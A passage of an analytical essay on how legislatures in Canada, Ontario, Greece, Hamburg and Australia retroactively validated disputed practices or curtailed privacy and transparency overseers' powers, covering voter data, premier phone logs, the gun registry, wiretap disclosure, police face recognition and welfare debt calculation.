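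However, the rules Parliament enacted are not very uniform, because each party writes its own policy. Caroline Simard, the Commissioner of Canada Elections, who has to enforce the Act, told the committee that her office would need expertise in 15 different policies, many of them vague and often revised.

The argument for uniformity also concerns the future, so it can't by itself justify backdating the exemption to 2000. To justify that, the government needed to show that provincial law had never applied. Rachel Pereira of the Privy Council Office told senators that the provisions merely clarified that federal law "exclusively governed" the parties all along. The parties had some grounds for believing this. Parliament had repeatedly declined to bring them under general privacy law, and an old Supreme Court of Canada decision had prevented a municipality from restricting election signs in a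 federal campaign.

But by 2025 an adjudicator and a judge had both rejected that reading, so it was not the uncontested understanding described in the Australian Law Reform Commission's test. Until 2018, federal law restricted what the parties could do with voter lists but did not require them to have a privacy policy, so for most of the backdated period there was hardly any federal regime that could have been exclusive.

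Two weeks after royal assent, the government introduced Bill C-25, an election bill with some of the promised safeguards. In *Still Not a Privacy Law*, Geist credits it with requiring parties to protect data in proportion to its sensitivity and to notify people of serious breaches. The bill would also stop parties from selling personal information. But each party would have to include these commitments in its own policy, and enforcement would depend on showing that it had breached that policy. The bill gives voters no right to see or correct their data and the federal privacy commissioner no role. It also leaves the override of provincial law and its backdating in place.

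### What remains of the British Columbia appeal

The parties obtained several adjournments of their appeal and argued that Bill C-4 might make it pointless. The British Columbia Court of Appeal nonetheless directed that it would hear the case before the end of May 2026, whatever the bill's effect, and would also hear argument on whether there was still anything to decide. The appeal may matter most for whether Parliament has the constitutional power to displace provincial privacy law in this way, a question Weatherill left open.

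Campaigners were still treating the exemption as in force well after that date. OpenMedia's *Our Data Isn't Political Currency* (2026) asks Canadians to support a petition for privacy law to cover all parties, which is due to reach the House of Commons in the autumn. It says voters have little ability to see, correct or delete the data that parties hold. This suggests that the appeal had not restored the residents' rights by then, though a campaign page is weak evidence of a lawsuit's status. If the judges hold that Bill C-4 has settled the matter, the residents will receive nothing under the provincial Act despite having won twice.

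### The Ontario premier's phone logs

The Ontario dispute began with a much smaller request. Premier Doug Ford gives out his personal phone number widely and doesn't use his official phone. The broadcaster Global News asked for logs of the government-related calls on his personal phone during one week of November 2022, when the government decided to allow building on the Greenbelt, an area of protected land around Toronto. In the opinion article *Hey Ford*, Spratt (2026), a lawyer who says Ford twice called him about justice policy, stresses that the dispute concerned call logs and not the content of any conversation. Spratt puts the number of days at 55 rather than seven, perhaps because there was more than one request.

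Ontario's freedom of information law covers records under the "control" of a public body. The government argued that a private phone bill belongs to the person who pays it. The Information and Privacy Commissioner's office looked instead at what the calls were about. On 29 November 2024 it issued order PO-4577-F, which required civil servants in the Cabinet Office to obtain the government-related entries from Ford and decide which of them to release. The order was binding, but the office suspended it while the government went to court.

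Three judges of the Divisional Court ruled against the government on 29 December 2025, finding this order and a companion order reasonable, according to the Western Standard's *Ontario court upholds order to seek Doug Ford’s personal phone logs*. The government then asked the Ontario Court of Appeal for permission to appeal.

On 13 March 2026 the Ontario government announced that it would exclude past and future communications of the premier, ministers, parliamentary assistants and their staff from the freedom-of-information law. The commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, called the plan "shocking" (Global News, *Transparency watchdog blasts ‘shocking’ Ontario plan to hide premier cellphone records*, 2026). The government put the change into Bill 97, its budget bill, which the legislature passed on 23 April by 57 votes to 33, without committee hearings. The bill received royal assent the next day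 (Burns, *Ontario FOI changes ‘one of the most serious attacks’*, 2026).

The exclusion applies retroactively to 1988, when the access law took effect. In her submission on the bill, Kosseim explained that it covers these records even if they concern government business and a ministry controls them. It therefore removes the test on which Ford had lost in court. It also affects requests unrelated to the phone. Global News (2026) had sought nine documents that the premier's staff had written in Google Docs, and that appeal looked likely to end once the law changed.

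### The premier's reasons and the commissioner's reply

Ford told reporters on 24 March that the changes were partly about protecting his phone records, according to Jones (2026), a reporter for The Canadian Press. He also argued that the changes would bring Ontario into line with the federal government and other provinces, that disclosure would expose residents who text him about their health, and that staff were spending thousands of hours on 75,000 access requests a year. His government added that the existing law was nearly 40 years old and had not kept up with technology.

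The number of requests is a real burden, and a legislature may reasonably decide to reduce it. That would be a reason for narrower rights or higher fees in future, but it is a weak reason to withhold records of one week of calls from 2022. The privacy reason applies poorly to the order, which covered a list of calls, not residents' messages, and allowed officials to sort the entries before releasing any. The law already protected health information. Removing the records from the Act also removes its privacy safeguards, so residents who write to the premier may have less protection than before. James Turk, who directs a centre for free expression at Toronto Metropolitan University, told Burns that no statute now requires anyone to protect those records.

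Kosseim disputed the comparison with other governments. In a submission quoted in Global News' *Ontario FOI changes will make it ‘less transparent’* (2026), she argued that no other Canadian jurisdiction excludes government records that a ministry controls, and that Ontario would become less open than even the federal government. She also warned that the law would encourage ministers to use personal phones and email accounts, which are easier to hack and stay with them after they leave office. She said the backdating sent a message that "if oversight bodies get in the way, just change the rules".

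Ford called her "politically driven". The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, said her word was "not gospel" and noted that she had lost a case about cabinet confidentiality in 2024. He had a point, since overseers do misread the law and their findings should be open to challenge. But the government won the 2024 case by persuading judges, and judges had already rejected its arguments in the phone case.

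### Whether the order can still be enforced

On 19 May 2026, less than four weeks after Bill 97 became law, the Court of Appeal refused the government permission to appeal. The commissioner's office then lifted its suspension of the order and gave the Cabinet Office 30 days to obtain the logs and decide what to release. The government had no appeal left, but the access law no longer covered the records.

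Global News (2026) predicted that officials would replace their earlier decision with a new one under the amended law. The commissioner's spokesperson seemed to accept that they could, saying that the Cabinet Office had to apply the law "as it currently stands", including Bill 97. Officials did replace the decision, according to Global News' *Ontario applies new transparency law to Premier Doug Ford’s cellphone, denies access* (2026).

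The order is therefore probably unenforceable, although no court has set it aside. The requester can appeal the new refusal to the commissioner, but the commissioner would have to apply the amended Act. Nor can the commissioner ask a judge to enforce the old order. *Ontario transparency watchdog warns government is dodging its orders* (Woodward, 2026) reports that her office can go to court over orders about health records and child services, but not over freedom of information orders. British Columbia's commissioner can go to court over freedom of information orders. Wilfully disobeying an order is an offence in Ontario, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove it against officials who relied on an Act of the legislature.

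The lack of an enforcement power matters beyond the phone logs. The commissioner's office told Woodward that more institutions were failing to comply with its orders than in the past. The labour ministry, for example, had to respond by 21 August 2026 to nine requests about a training fund that the province's auditor general had criticised as unfair, and a month later it had not done so. A government can often withhold records by simply not responding. The province needed a retroactive law for the phone logs perhaps because the premier faced a well-publicised court defeat that he could not quietly ignore.

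The changes could still be struck down in court or repealed. The campaign group Democracy Watch said in April that it was considering a constitutional challenge, though Canadian courts generally accept clearly worded retroactive laws outside criminal matters. Both main opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win power. Before the bill passed, Kosseim warned that the right of access would be very difficult to restore once removed. However, the federal Parliament has made a reversal of this kind before.

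### The gun registry records

Stephen Harper's Conservative government introduced a bill to abolish Canada's registry of rifles and shotguns on 25 October 2011. The Act took effect in April 2012 and required officials to destroy the records as soon as feasible. Shortly before it took effect, a Quebec resident named Bill Clennett requested the data under the federal Access to Information Act. Public bodies may not destroy records to avoid answering such a request. The Information Commissioner, Suzanne Legault, reminded the public safety minister of this, and he assured her in writing that the police would respect the right of access.

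The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which ran the registry, destroyed the data that October anyway. It kept only Quebec's records, because the province was suing to obtain them. Clennett received an incomplete response and complained. In March 2015 Legault upheld his complaint, recommended that the police process the surviving Quebec records, and referred the destruction to the Attorney General as a possible offence. Her findings were advisory, because the federal commissioner could not issue binding orders until 2019.

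The government responded within about six weeks. Bill C-59, a budget bill introduced on 7 May 2015, retroactively exempted the registry records from the access law as of 25 October 2011. It also gave officials immunity from legal proceedings over the destruction of the records. The government had first proposed abolishing the registry on that October date, so the backdating gave legal effect to the abolition bill before Parliament had voted on it.

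Harper's ministers said that they were closing a loophole. Parliament had voted to destroy the records, and in their view an access request should not be able to prevent that. Their argument is stronger than it may appear, because two federal statutes did conflict. But the abolition Act had expressly set aside the record-keeping rules in the archives and privacy laws without mentioning the access law. The minister's written assurance suggests that this was not an oversight and that the government understood in 2012 that the access law still applied.

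Bill C-59 became law on 23 June 2015. Legault and Clennett challenged it in the Ontario Superior Court, arguing that it violated freedom of expression and the rule of law. The Federal Court meanwhile secured a copy of the surviving data. Because the law had defeated Clennett's own request, joining him gave Legault a plausible way to avoid the standing problem that later stopped the EDPS. The challenge never reached a judgment. After the Conservatives lost the October election, the litigants put the case on hold while they looked for a settlement.

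Bill C-71, a firearms Act that received royal assent in June 2019, repealed the 2015 amendments and made the access law apply again to the surviving records. But the police had erased the records from other provinces in 2012, so restoring the legal right of access could not bring them back.

### Speed, omnibus bills and self-interest

| | Federal parties | Premier's phone logs | Gun registry |
|---|---|---|---|
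| Commissioner's finding | March 2022 | November 2024 | March 2015 |
| Retroactive law | Bill C-4, March 2026 | Bill 97, April 2026 | Bill C-59, June 2015 |
| Time between them | 4 years | 17 months | 3 months |
| Backdated to | May 2000 | 1988 | October 2011 |
| Main subject of the bill | Cost of living | Provincial budget | Federal budget |
| Who gained | The federal parties | The premier, ministers and their staff | Police and officials |

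The time between a commissioner's finding and the law overriding it mostly depended on how long each government was willing to litigate. Ontario lost in the Divisional Court, then passed Bill 97 before the Court of Appeal had decided whether to take the case. The federal government first tried a weaker amendment. After a judge found it insufficient, the government introduced a retroactive one, Bill C-4, in the month the appeal was due to be heard. Harper's government had no such litigation to wait for, but it faced a possible criminal investigation.

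All three governments used an omnibus bill, which combines unrelated measures in a single vote. A member who dislikes one clause has to oppose the rest of the bill too, and in Bill C-4 the rest was cost-of-living relief. Jim Balsillie, a technology entrepreneur who founded the Centre for Digital Rights, told the Senate committee that measures affecting democratic integrity should not be "held hostage" to affordability relief. Omnibus bills also tend to go to finance committees, whose members may know little about privacy law. As a result, the Senate's legal affairs committee studied a text it could not amend.

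The omnibus bills reduced the attention that each change received, but none of the three governments clearly needed one to win the vote. Harper and Ford had majorities, and the House of Commons recorded that every recognised party supported the relevant part of Bill C-4. A separate bill to exempt political parties from privacy law would probably have passed as well, but its sponsors would have had to defend it. Governments also use omnibus bills for ordinary reasons, chiefly to save parliamentary time.

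The vote on Bill C-4 shows how self-interest can weaken parliamentary scrutiny. In Ontario, the opposition had good reason to attack a law that protected the premier, and it did so loudly, although it lacked the votes to stop him. The largest parties in the federal House had no such incentive to attack Bill C-4, because they all kept voter files and three of them had gone to court together to resist the provincial law. According to an analysis published by McMaster University (2026), they banded together to change the law when they risked losing again on appeal. Harper's ministers were protecting the police and officials more than themselves, although one minister had given the assurance that the police then broke.

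Senators don't run for election, so they were better placed to judge the parties' data practices. They were also the only legislators to amend Part 4. But the House told them to defer to it on election law, and they did. That convention makes sense for most election rules, because an appointed chamber should have little say in how elected politicians campaign. In this case, it removed the only check within Parliament on the parties as they decided whether their own past conduct had been lawful.

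## Greek phone tapping and Hamburg face recognition: laws that cut the overseer's powers

The Canadian laws changed the rules that the commissioners applied, but a legislature can also leave the rules alone and limit what the overseer can do when they are broken. In 2021 the Greek Parliament barred its communications privacy authority from telling people that the intelligence service had tapped their phones on national security grounds. In 2019 the German city-state of Hamburg passed a police law under which its data protection commissioner can object to what the police do with data but can't order them to stop. Unjustified tapping remained illegal in Greece, and the Hamburg police still had to follow data protection law.

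Neither law overturned a finding that was still in force. The Greek authority had not yet ruled when Parliament acted, and a Hamburg court had annulled the commissioner's order seven weeks before the new police law.

### The Greek ban on disclosing past surveillance

The Greek constitution's article on the secrecy of communications provides for an independent body, the Hellenic Authority for Communication Security and Privacy (ADAE). The intelligence service, EYP, needs a prosecutor's order to intercept someone's calls. A 1994 law allowed ADAE to tell people about an interception after it had ended, as long as this did not endanger the interception's purpose.

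In August 2020 the journalist Thanasis Koukakis, who was investigating Greek banking scandals, asked ADAE whether his phone had been tapped. in.gr (2022) later reported that EYP appeared to have put him under surveillance. ADAE had still not answered him in March 2021, when Parliament passed Law 4790/2021, which dealt mostly with the pandemic. Article 87 forbade ADAE to tell anyone about an interception ordered on national security grounds, even after it had ended and even if disclosure would do no harm. The ban also covered past surveillance, so it applied to Koukakis's request.

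ADAE had not ruled on whether the surveillance of Koukakis was lawful, so Parliament had no finding to cancel. Instead, it stopped ADAE from giving him the one fact he needed in order to complain. The timing alone doesn't prove that the government acted because of his request, though it does suggest it.

The ban's stated purpose was to protect national security. If ADAE informs people whenever disclosure is harmless, a foreign agent who asks and gets no answer can guess that they are being watched, and a blanket ban prevents this. But the old rule already let ADAE stay silent where disclosure was dangerous, and the ban covered many cases. Prosecutors issued 11,680 national security orders in 2019, 13,751 in 2020 and 15,475 in 2021, according to ADAE figures reported by Keep Talking Greece (2022). The number of targets was probably lower, because one person can be the subject of several orders.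 ADAE said in the same report that the ban was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights.

### The Androulakis case

The challenge came from Nikos Androulakis, a member of the European Parliament who became leader of the Greek party PASOK in December 2021. In July 2022 the EU institutions' cybersecurity service confirmed that someone had tried to hack his phone with the spyware Predator. The European Court of Human Rights' *Androulakis c. Grèce* (2026) sets out what followed. Androulakis alerted ADAE, which inspected his phone company on 4 August. By his account, the inspection showed that EYP had separately ordered the company to intercept his calls in the autumn of 2021. On 8 August the prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, confirmed the interception on television and called it legal.

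Article 87 had removed ADAE's power to inform people but let it keep inspecting. When Androulakis asked for his file and the full text of the order, ADAE refused on 13 September 2022, citing the ban, even though it thought the ban breached human rights. Androulakis took ADAE to court in November.

The government replaced the ban while his case was pending. Its bill, which became Law 5002/2022 that December, allowed disclosure after three years. Proto Thema's *Kyriakos Mitsotakis* (2022) reported that the president of ADAE, the head of EYP and a prosecutor would decide by majority, so the prosecutor and the head of EYP, the service that had done the tapping, could outvote ADAE. EYP would delete its files six months after an operation but keep the reasons for the operation on record for ten years.

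Mitsotakis presented the bill as a brave response to the scandal, and parts of it tightened the rules. Two prosecutors would have to approve each surveillance request, and the Speaker of Parliament would also have to approve requests targeting politicians. ADAE complained that the government had not consulted it on a bill that "drastically changes" a framework almost 30 years old (Keep Talking Greece's *Privacy watchdog ADAE says it was not consulted on draft wiretapping bill* (2022)).

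On 5 April 2024 the full bench of the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, unanimously held Article 87 invalid. According to the court's summary, *ΣτΕ 465/2024 Ολομ* (2024), national security can justify more serious intrusions than ordinary crime-fighting can. The judges reasoned that the state must therefore tell the target afterwards, once disclosure is safe, to balance its wide discretion. They held that the ban went too far because it applied even when disclosure was safe, and that it breached the constitutional right to secret communications, the EU's rules on electronic privacy and the European Convention on Human Rights.

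The judges sent the request back to ADAE to decide under the rule in force before 2021. They refused to apply the 2022 law to pending requests about earlier surveillance, partly because that law had no transitional provisions. In effect, this created an exception for pending cases that Parliament had not written. The exception may not last, since a legislature could add the missing clause, as Canada's Parliament did in Bill C-4 after a judge pointed out the gap.

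On 29 May 2024 ADAE gave Androulakis only the dates of the interception, 14 September to 17 December 2021, and the numbers of the prosecutor's orders. It told him that it had been unable to learn the reasons. Yet according to the Council of State's summary, ADAE's president is entitled to see the full text of such an order. Androulakis maintains that EYP refused to disclose the reasons. Citing a press report, he also maintains that it had destroyed the documents. He has taken the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which in December 2025 asked the parties whether Greece had failed to carry out the 2024 judgment.

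In a second case in March 2026, the Council of State gave the intelligence service, EYP, three months to hand over a surveillance file, according to To Vima's *Greece's Top Court Orders Intelligence Agency to Open Spy Files*. If EYP says it has destroyed the file, it must name the law that allowed this and reconstruct the contents.

### How the Hamburg police searched for faces

Riots broke out around the G20 summit in Hamburg in July 2017. To find the offenders, the police collected about 100 terabytes of photographs and video and loaded 17 terabytes of this material into a face recognition program called Videmo 360. The data protection commissioner's office (HmbBfDI) describes the system in its later deletion order, *Einsatz der Gesichtserkennungssoftware „Videmo 360“ durch die Polizei Hamburg* (2018).

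The program searched about 32,000 files for faces. For each face it measured features such as the distance between the eyes and the shape of the nose, then saved the measurements as a mathematical model, called a template, with a note of where in the footage the face appeared. From March 2018, if an officer saw someone in the footage who seemed to be committing an offence and the prosecutors agreed to a search, the program could compare that person's face with every stored template in about ten minutes. The officer discarded the false matches, added the correct ones to the suspect's profile and searched again until nothing new appeared. A profile could grow to more than 2,000 images and show what the person had done before and after the offence.

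Most of the people in the database were probably not suspects. The police had loaded recordings from eight commuter rail stations without reviewing them first. The recordings from Altona station ran from noon on 6 July to the evening of 10 July, so the database could have included a face template for anyone who changed trains there that weekend. The public had also uploaded thousands of clips, and the police kept those with some connection to the unrest, whether or not they showed a crime. There was no count of the people in the database.

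### The deletion order and the judgment

The commissioner, Johannes Caspar, formally objected in August 2018. Hamburg's interior minister rejected the objection, and on 18 December 2018 Caspar ordered the ministry to delete the templates, but not the footage. He argued that no law properly authorised the templates. The Federal Data Protection Act lets police process biometric data when strictly necessary, but he considered that clause too vague to justify analysing the faces of thousands of uninvolved people. He thought only a legislature could permit this, and that it would have to specify the offences, the material and the period, and require safeguards such as a judge's approval.

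The ministry sued in January 2019. It argued that the police had not linked the database to any other, that each search belonged to a specific investigation, and that officers would need years to review the footage by eye. The police kept using the system in the meantime, running 92 more searches after the order for a total of 782, according to *Face recognition after G20* (2019).

Hamburg's administrative court (Verwaltungsgericht Hamburg) annulled the order on 23 October 2019 in *Urteil 17 K 203/19*. The judges held that Caspar had assessed what the police might do with the templates, such as reconstructing people's movements and contacts, instead of what they actually did. They found the database plainly necessary, since he had not disputed that manual review would take years. They also doubted that an administrative body could set aside an Act of parliament because it found the Act too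 vague. Even if Caspar had been right about the law, they added, he should have considered milder orders, such as requiring the police to log every access, put the search rules in writing and prove that they eventually deleted the data.

The point about milder orders is persuasive, and a narrower order might have survived. But the judgment contains facts that support Caspar's distrust. The police had never drawn up the formal document that should have established the database. They relied instead on a system description that they said had much the same content. A prosecutor told the court that he had limited searches to medium and serious crime, but he had given that instruction only orally. The judges replied that the uses Caspar feared would break existing law. That is reassuring only if somebody can enforce the law against the police, and Hamburg's government had by then proposed to weaken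 the commissioner's power to do so.

### What the police law of December 2019 changed

The government submitted its police bill to the state parliament on 30 July 2019, according to the Humanistische Union's *Die HU protestiert gegen geplante Hamburger Polizeigesetze* (2019). The bill came seven months after the order and twelve weeks before the judgment, so it was not a response to the court's criticism of Caspar. The law is dated 12 December 2019 and appeared in the official gazette on 23 December.

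Under section 72 of the law (*Gesetz über die Datenverarbeitung der Polizei und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften*, Hamburgisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt, 2019), a commissioner who finds a breach objects and sets the police a deadline to respond. The commissioner may also warn the police that planned processing would probably be unlawful. If a breach continues after the police have responded, the commissioner may have a court establish that it exists ("gerichtlich feststellen lassen"). The section does not let the commissioner order the police to change, stop or erase anything.

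The change also reverses who has to sue. In the G20 dispute, the ministry had to sue to overturn the order. Under section 72, if the police disagree, the commissioner has to sue and can win only a declaration. Even that may have been a concession, since Jungle World reports that the first draft would have removed the power to give orders entirely and that lawyers criticised it fiercely.

The change was narrower than some of the coverage suggested. The new law governs police work to prevent danger, which includes preventing crimes and preparing to prosecute future ones. The G20 database was for prosecuting past crimes, and Caspar had based his order on a different statute. The new law therefore did not cancel his order, and it seems to have left intact the power he had used to make it. *Face recognition after G20* called the bill "political revenge", which goes further than the evidence. But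 the article also notes that Caspar had used his power to instruct the police only once, over the G20 database, so it is plausible that the experience influenced the ministry.

The government's stated reason was that a power to give the police orders was incompatible with "the need for constant availability of lawfully collected data". This concern is real, because the police can't recover data erased under a mistaken order, and the court did find this order mistaken. But the ministry's lawsuit had already protected the data, and the police kept searching the templates until the court ruled. The government also assumed the point in dispute when it called the data "lawfully collected", since the commissioner would issue an order only after concluding that the processing was unlawful.

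The police deleted the database even though no order compelled them to at that point. *Polizei Hamburg* (2020) reported the deletion on 28 May 2020 and said that Caspar had raised concerns about how the police logged access to the templates. Caspar had applied for permission to appeal against the judgment (Identity Week's *Hamburg deletes facial database for G20*). By then, the templates had been available to the police for more than two years.

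### Why the loss of a power is harder to see and to challenge

A validation law has to identify the practice it validates. If a bill declares every photograph taken by a rail operator lawful, opponents can ask why the operator broke the law and who gains from the bill. A clause on an overseer's powers need not mention the practice. Hamburg's section 72 is one of 78 sections in a complete rewrite of the police data law, and a reader would have to know the earlier law to notice the missing power.

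The Greek ban kept people from finding out that their phones had been tapped, so they couldn't contest it. Koukakis at least suspected something, but Androulakis learned of the interception only because a check for spyware had led him to complain to ADAE. Without that check, there might have been no claimant and therefore no judgment.

When a law limits an overseer's powers, it is also harder to say what a court should strike down. A claimant can attack a validation law for taking away an existing claim, but a law that limits an overseer leaves the claim in place and removes the help needed to pursue it. In Hamburg, a critic could cite the EU directive on police data, which requires supervisors to have effective corrective powers and lists the power to issue orders as an example. The government could answer that an example is not a requirement, and that the commissioner's power to go to court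 is effective enough.

Overseers may have a slightly better chance of suing over laws that cut their powers than over the other kinds. The EU's data protection supervisor failed in the Europol case because it had formally lost none of its powers. An overseer that has lost some could at least cite that loss, but national rules determine whether a national court would hear the case.

Cutting an overseer's powers shields a practice less completely than validating it does. The practice stays unlawful, so a victim who finds out can still sue, and Hamburg's police law expressly preserves a right to compensation for unlawful processing. A later parliament can also restore the overseer's powers without having to revive claims that an earlier one extinguished. This works only if the evidence survives, which is uncertain where an agency deletes its files within months.

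### Constitutional protection after decision 465/2024

The Greek decision shows that a constitution can protect an overseer's work through the rights of the people under surveillance. The Council of State restored ADAE's power to inform targets because they had a right to the information. It relied on the first paragraph of Article 19 of the constitution, which protects private communications. The summary of its decision does not rely on the second paragraph, which provides for ADAE.

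Hamburg's commissioner also has constitutional status. The administrative court noted that the state constitution regulates the office's responsibilities, independence and appointment, but the judges used this only to settle a procedural point. The state parliament still passed section 72. A constitution that guarantees an overseer's existence and independence may still let ordinary legislation determine its powers.

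The Greek decision offers little guidance on retroactivity, because EYP tapped Androulakis's phone several months after Parliament had passed the ban, so it was not retroactive in his case. The judges objected to the ban because it was absolute. A legislature could therefore try a milder restriction, as Greece had already done with its 2022 law. Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Deems Surveillance Powers Unconstitutional* (2024) points out that the ruling does not extend to that law. The reasoning based on EU privacy rules is also limited, because those rules apply when the state works through a phone company. Someone the state targeted directly with spyware would have to rely mainly on the constitution and the European Convention.

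## Australian welfare debts calculated by an unlawful method

In December 2025, Australia's federal parliament retroactively legalised income apportionment, a method of calculating welfare debts that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, had found unlawful. Parliament left the Ombudsman's powers unchanged and offered people up to A$600 for each affected debt. Services Australia, which pays benefits, may have used the method on 5.5 million debts worth A$4.4 billion. About 3 million people owed these debts or had already repaid them.

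### How income apportionment worked

Australian benefits fall as a recipient's wages rise, and the agency calculates the reduction each fortnight. Until 7 December 2020, the Social Security Act required it to count wages in the fortnight in which the recipient "first earned, derived or received" them. This was normally the fortnight in which the work was done, even if the employer paid later. But employers' pay periods often did not match benefit fortnights, and many payslips gave a total without the days worked. When the agency could not tell which fortnight the work was done in, it spread the pay evenly over the days of the pay period, so some could be counted in the wrong fortnight.

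Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of wages above A$150. Maria's employer pays her A$140 for a Monday-to-Sunday week in which she worked only on the Tuesday. Her benefit fortnight ends on the Wednesday of that week. She had no other wages in that fortnight and A$400 in the next.

| | Lawful assessment | Apportioned assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Wages counted, first fortnight | A$140 | A$60 |
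| Wages counted, second fortnight | A$400 | A$480 |
| Benefit, first fortnight | A$600 | A$600 |
| Benefit, second fortnight | A$475 | A$435 |
| Total benefit | A$1,075 | A$1,035 |

Apportionment treats Maria as earning A$20 a day, which moves four days' earnings, A$80, into the second fortnight. That money reduces her benefit by A$40 in the second fortnight, whereas in the first it was within her allowance and did not reduce her benefit. If the agency had paid her the correct A$1,075, a later review would have given her a debt of A$40 that she did not owe.

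If she had worked on the Saturday instead, the lawful total would have been A$1,005, and apportionment would have left her A$30 better off. The method could therefore set a benefit too high or too low. *Miscalculation*, Klapdor's briefing for members of parliament, gives an example using the benefit rates of March 2020. The benefit calculated from the recipient's reported earnings was A$526.50 over two fortnights, while apportionment produced A$463.80, resulting in a debt of A$62.70.

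Income apportionment differed from the income averaging used in Robodebt, the scheme under which the agency raised unlawful debts between 2015 and 2019. Robodebt took income from tax records and averaged it across fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including those when they had no job. Apportionment used actual payslips and shifted wages by days, not months. The government refunded or cancelled the debts based on averaged tax data. But Robodebt's compliance programs also raised some debts from payslips and bank statements, and Klapdor thinks the agency probably used apportionment for many of those.

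### The Ombudsman's two investigations

Senators questioned the practice in October 2020. In early 2021 several tribunal decisions rejected the practice, although others upheld it. Services Australia stopped raising new debts of this kind in mid-2021 but did not pause collection of existing ones until October 2023. The agency and the Department of Social Services, which is responsible for benefits policy, first told the Ombudsman about the problem in February 2023.

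On 2 August 2023 the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced that the agencies had misinterpreted the Act and applied it unlawfully from at least 2003 until 7 December 2020 (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Ombudsman's Investigation*, 2023). His statement, *Lessons in lawfulness* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2023), made four recommendations, mainly that the agencies settle what the law required. The agencies approached the Solicitor-General, who told them to first see whether the lawyers who had already advised them could agree. The agencies then thought the error might affect about 100,000 debts.

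In December 2023 a second report, *Accountability in Action* (Anderson, 2023), examined what the agencies had done about the error. They still had not worked out its effect on people's payments, and they had no strategy for correcting it or explaining it to those affected. Anderson suggested that a large-scale waiver of debts might be the fairest solution. Better sampling later raised the estimate from 100,000 debts to 5.5 million. According to Klapdor, officials have since said that the unlawful use goes back to at least 1991 and they could not find out when or why it began.

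These findings were advisory, so the government was not trying to escape an order. The agencies accepted eleven of the twelve recommendations and part of the other, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Income apportionment*. By 2025 the government agreed that the method had generally been unlawful, but how much it owed the people who had paid was still in dispute.

### The government's six options

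The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment*, an analysis published with the bill, began with a sample of 970 old debts involving wages. Staff found apportionment in 614 of them and had enough information to recalculate 409. Of those, 272 fell, 126 rose and 11 stayed the same. Only 29 fell to zero, and the median change was less than A$100.

The department concluded that the effect on most debts was small. That is fair for the typical debt, but the debts that fell lost about a fifth of their combined value, a substantial overcharge. The sample also left out debts from before 2003, and staff did not ask employers or banks for missing records.

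The department then compared six options. Its cost figures cover the time that individuals, businesses and community organisations would spend over ten years, but not refunds or the agency's staff costs. To score each option, officials rated its fairness and timeliness for six groups of people and organisations on a scale from −3 to +3, averaged the two ratings for each group and added the six averages.

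| Option | Cost over ten years | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the paused debts on hold | No estimate | −3 |
| Waive every potentially affected debt and refund repayments | Saves A$18.2 million | −1 |
| Find and recalculate every affected debt | A$1,422 million | −8 |
| Validate the method | A$2.8 million | +1 |
| Validate it and waive up to A$200 of each paused debt | Saves A$0.8 million | +1 |
| Validate it and open a compensation scheme | A$58.7 million | +2 |

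Recalculation was probably never realistic. The agency needed between 7.5 and 30 hours to recalculate each debt. If 63 per cent of the 5.5 million debts were affected, as the sample implied, recalculating them would have taken about 26 million hours even at the lower figure, or about 15,000 years of full-time work. The debts were 19 years old on average, and recalculation would have increased nearly a third of them. Doing nothing would have left about 160,000 debts and reviews on hold indefinitely, and the department knew of people whose unresolved debts had affected their loan applications and job opportunities.

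A full waiver was a more serious alternative. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wanted one for all affected debts, while Economic Justice Australia, a network of welfare lawyers, wanted one for current debts. The department objected that a full waiver would mean refunding about A$4 billion, much of it to people whose debts were correct. In the sample, more than 90 per cent of debts remained after recalculation.

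The scoring is less persuasive than these figures. For fairness to people with affected debts, officials gave the waiver +3 and the compensation scheme +2. They marked the waiver down partly because it would take years. Yet they scored the compensation scheme positively for timeliness, although the agency might be processing applications until June 2029. They also gave all six groups equal weight, so employers and banks counted as much as the people with wrong debts. In *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment*, the Office of Impact Analysis, the government's reviewer, rated the analysis "adequate", the second-lowest of four grades, and wanted more detail on costs and benefits.

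The department chose validation with compensation. It argued that apportionment arose from a genuine misunderstanding and was a reasonable way to assess need from payslips, and that validation would give people certainty without reopening old debts. The government could have paid compensation without validation, but people could then have refused the payment and asked for a recalculation, which it wanted to avoid.

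### Schedule 1 of the 2025 Act, clause by clause

Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (Act No. 79 of 2025) received royal assent on 4 December 2025, three months after the government published the bill. Schedule 1, which took effect the next day, adds a new part to the Social Security Act.

- The opening provisions cover wages earned between 1 July 1991 and 6 December 2020 and write the formula into law. It divides the pay by the number of days in the pay period, then multiplies the result by the number of those days that fall in the benefit fortnight. For Maria's second fortnight, that is 140 ÷ 7 × 4, or A$80.
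- The main validation clause covers anything done before 5 December 2025. It "is taken never to have been, invalid or ineffective merely because" the agency used the formula. The word "merely" keeps other objections alive, so Maria could still dispute a debt based on the wrong wage.
- A further subsection applies the validation despite its effect on "accrued rights", meaning rights that people already had.
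- Another subsection excludes income averaging under Robodebt and lists the programs by name.
- Two parallel clauses validate apportionment for a former youth training allowance and for old payments to farming households.
- Section 1117C preserves claims based on an "accrued general law right", which means one that comes from judge-made law and not from a statute. People can start or continue such claims as if Parliament had never passed the Act, but only in the Federal Court or the High Court.
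- Section 1117D and two parallel sections deal with calculations made after the Act began about wages from before 7 December 2020. The decision-maker must use the fortnight in which the person earned the wages, if the information on hand shows it. Failing that, the decision-maker apportions the wages if the pay period is known, and otherwise counts them in the fortnight in which the person received them.

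Section 1117C is unusually generous for a validation law because it protects people who have not yet sued as well as those with pending cases. Someone who repaid too much might argue, for example, that the government had no right to keep the money. The drafters may have been thinking of Australia's constitutional ban on taking property without just terms. But few people would go to the Federal Court over A$100, so the section is mainly useful for large debts and group claims.

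Section 1117D also applies to new calculations about old wages, making apportionment the standard method wherever a payslip shows the pay period but not the days worked. The decision-maker does not have to look for better evidence, such as an employer's roster, because the test depends on the information already held.

### The payments of up to A$600

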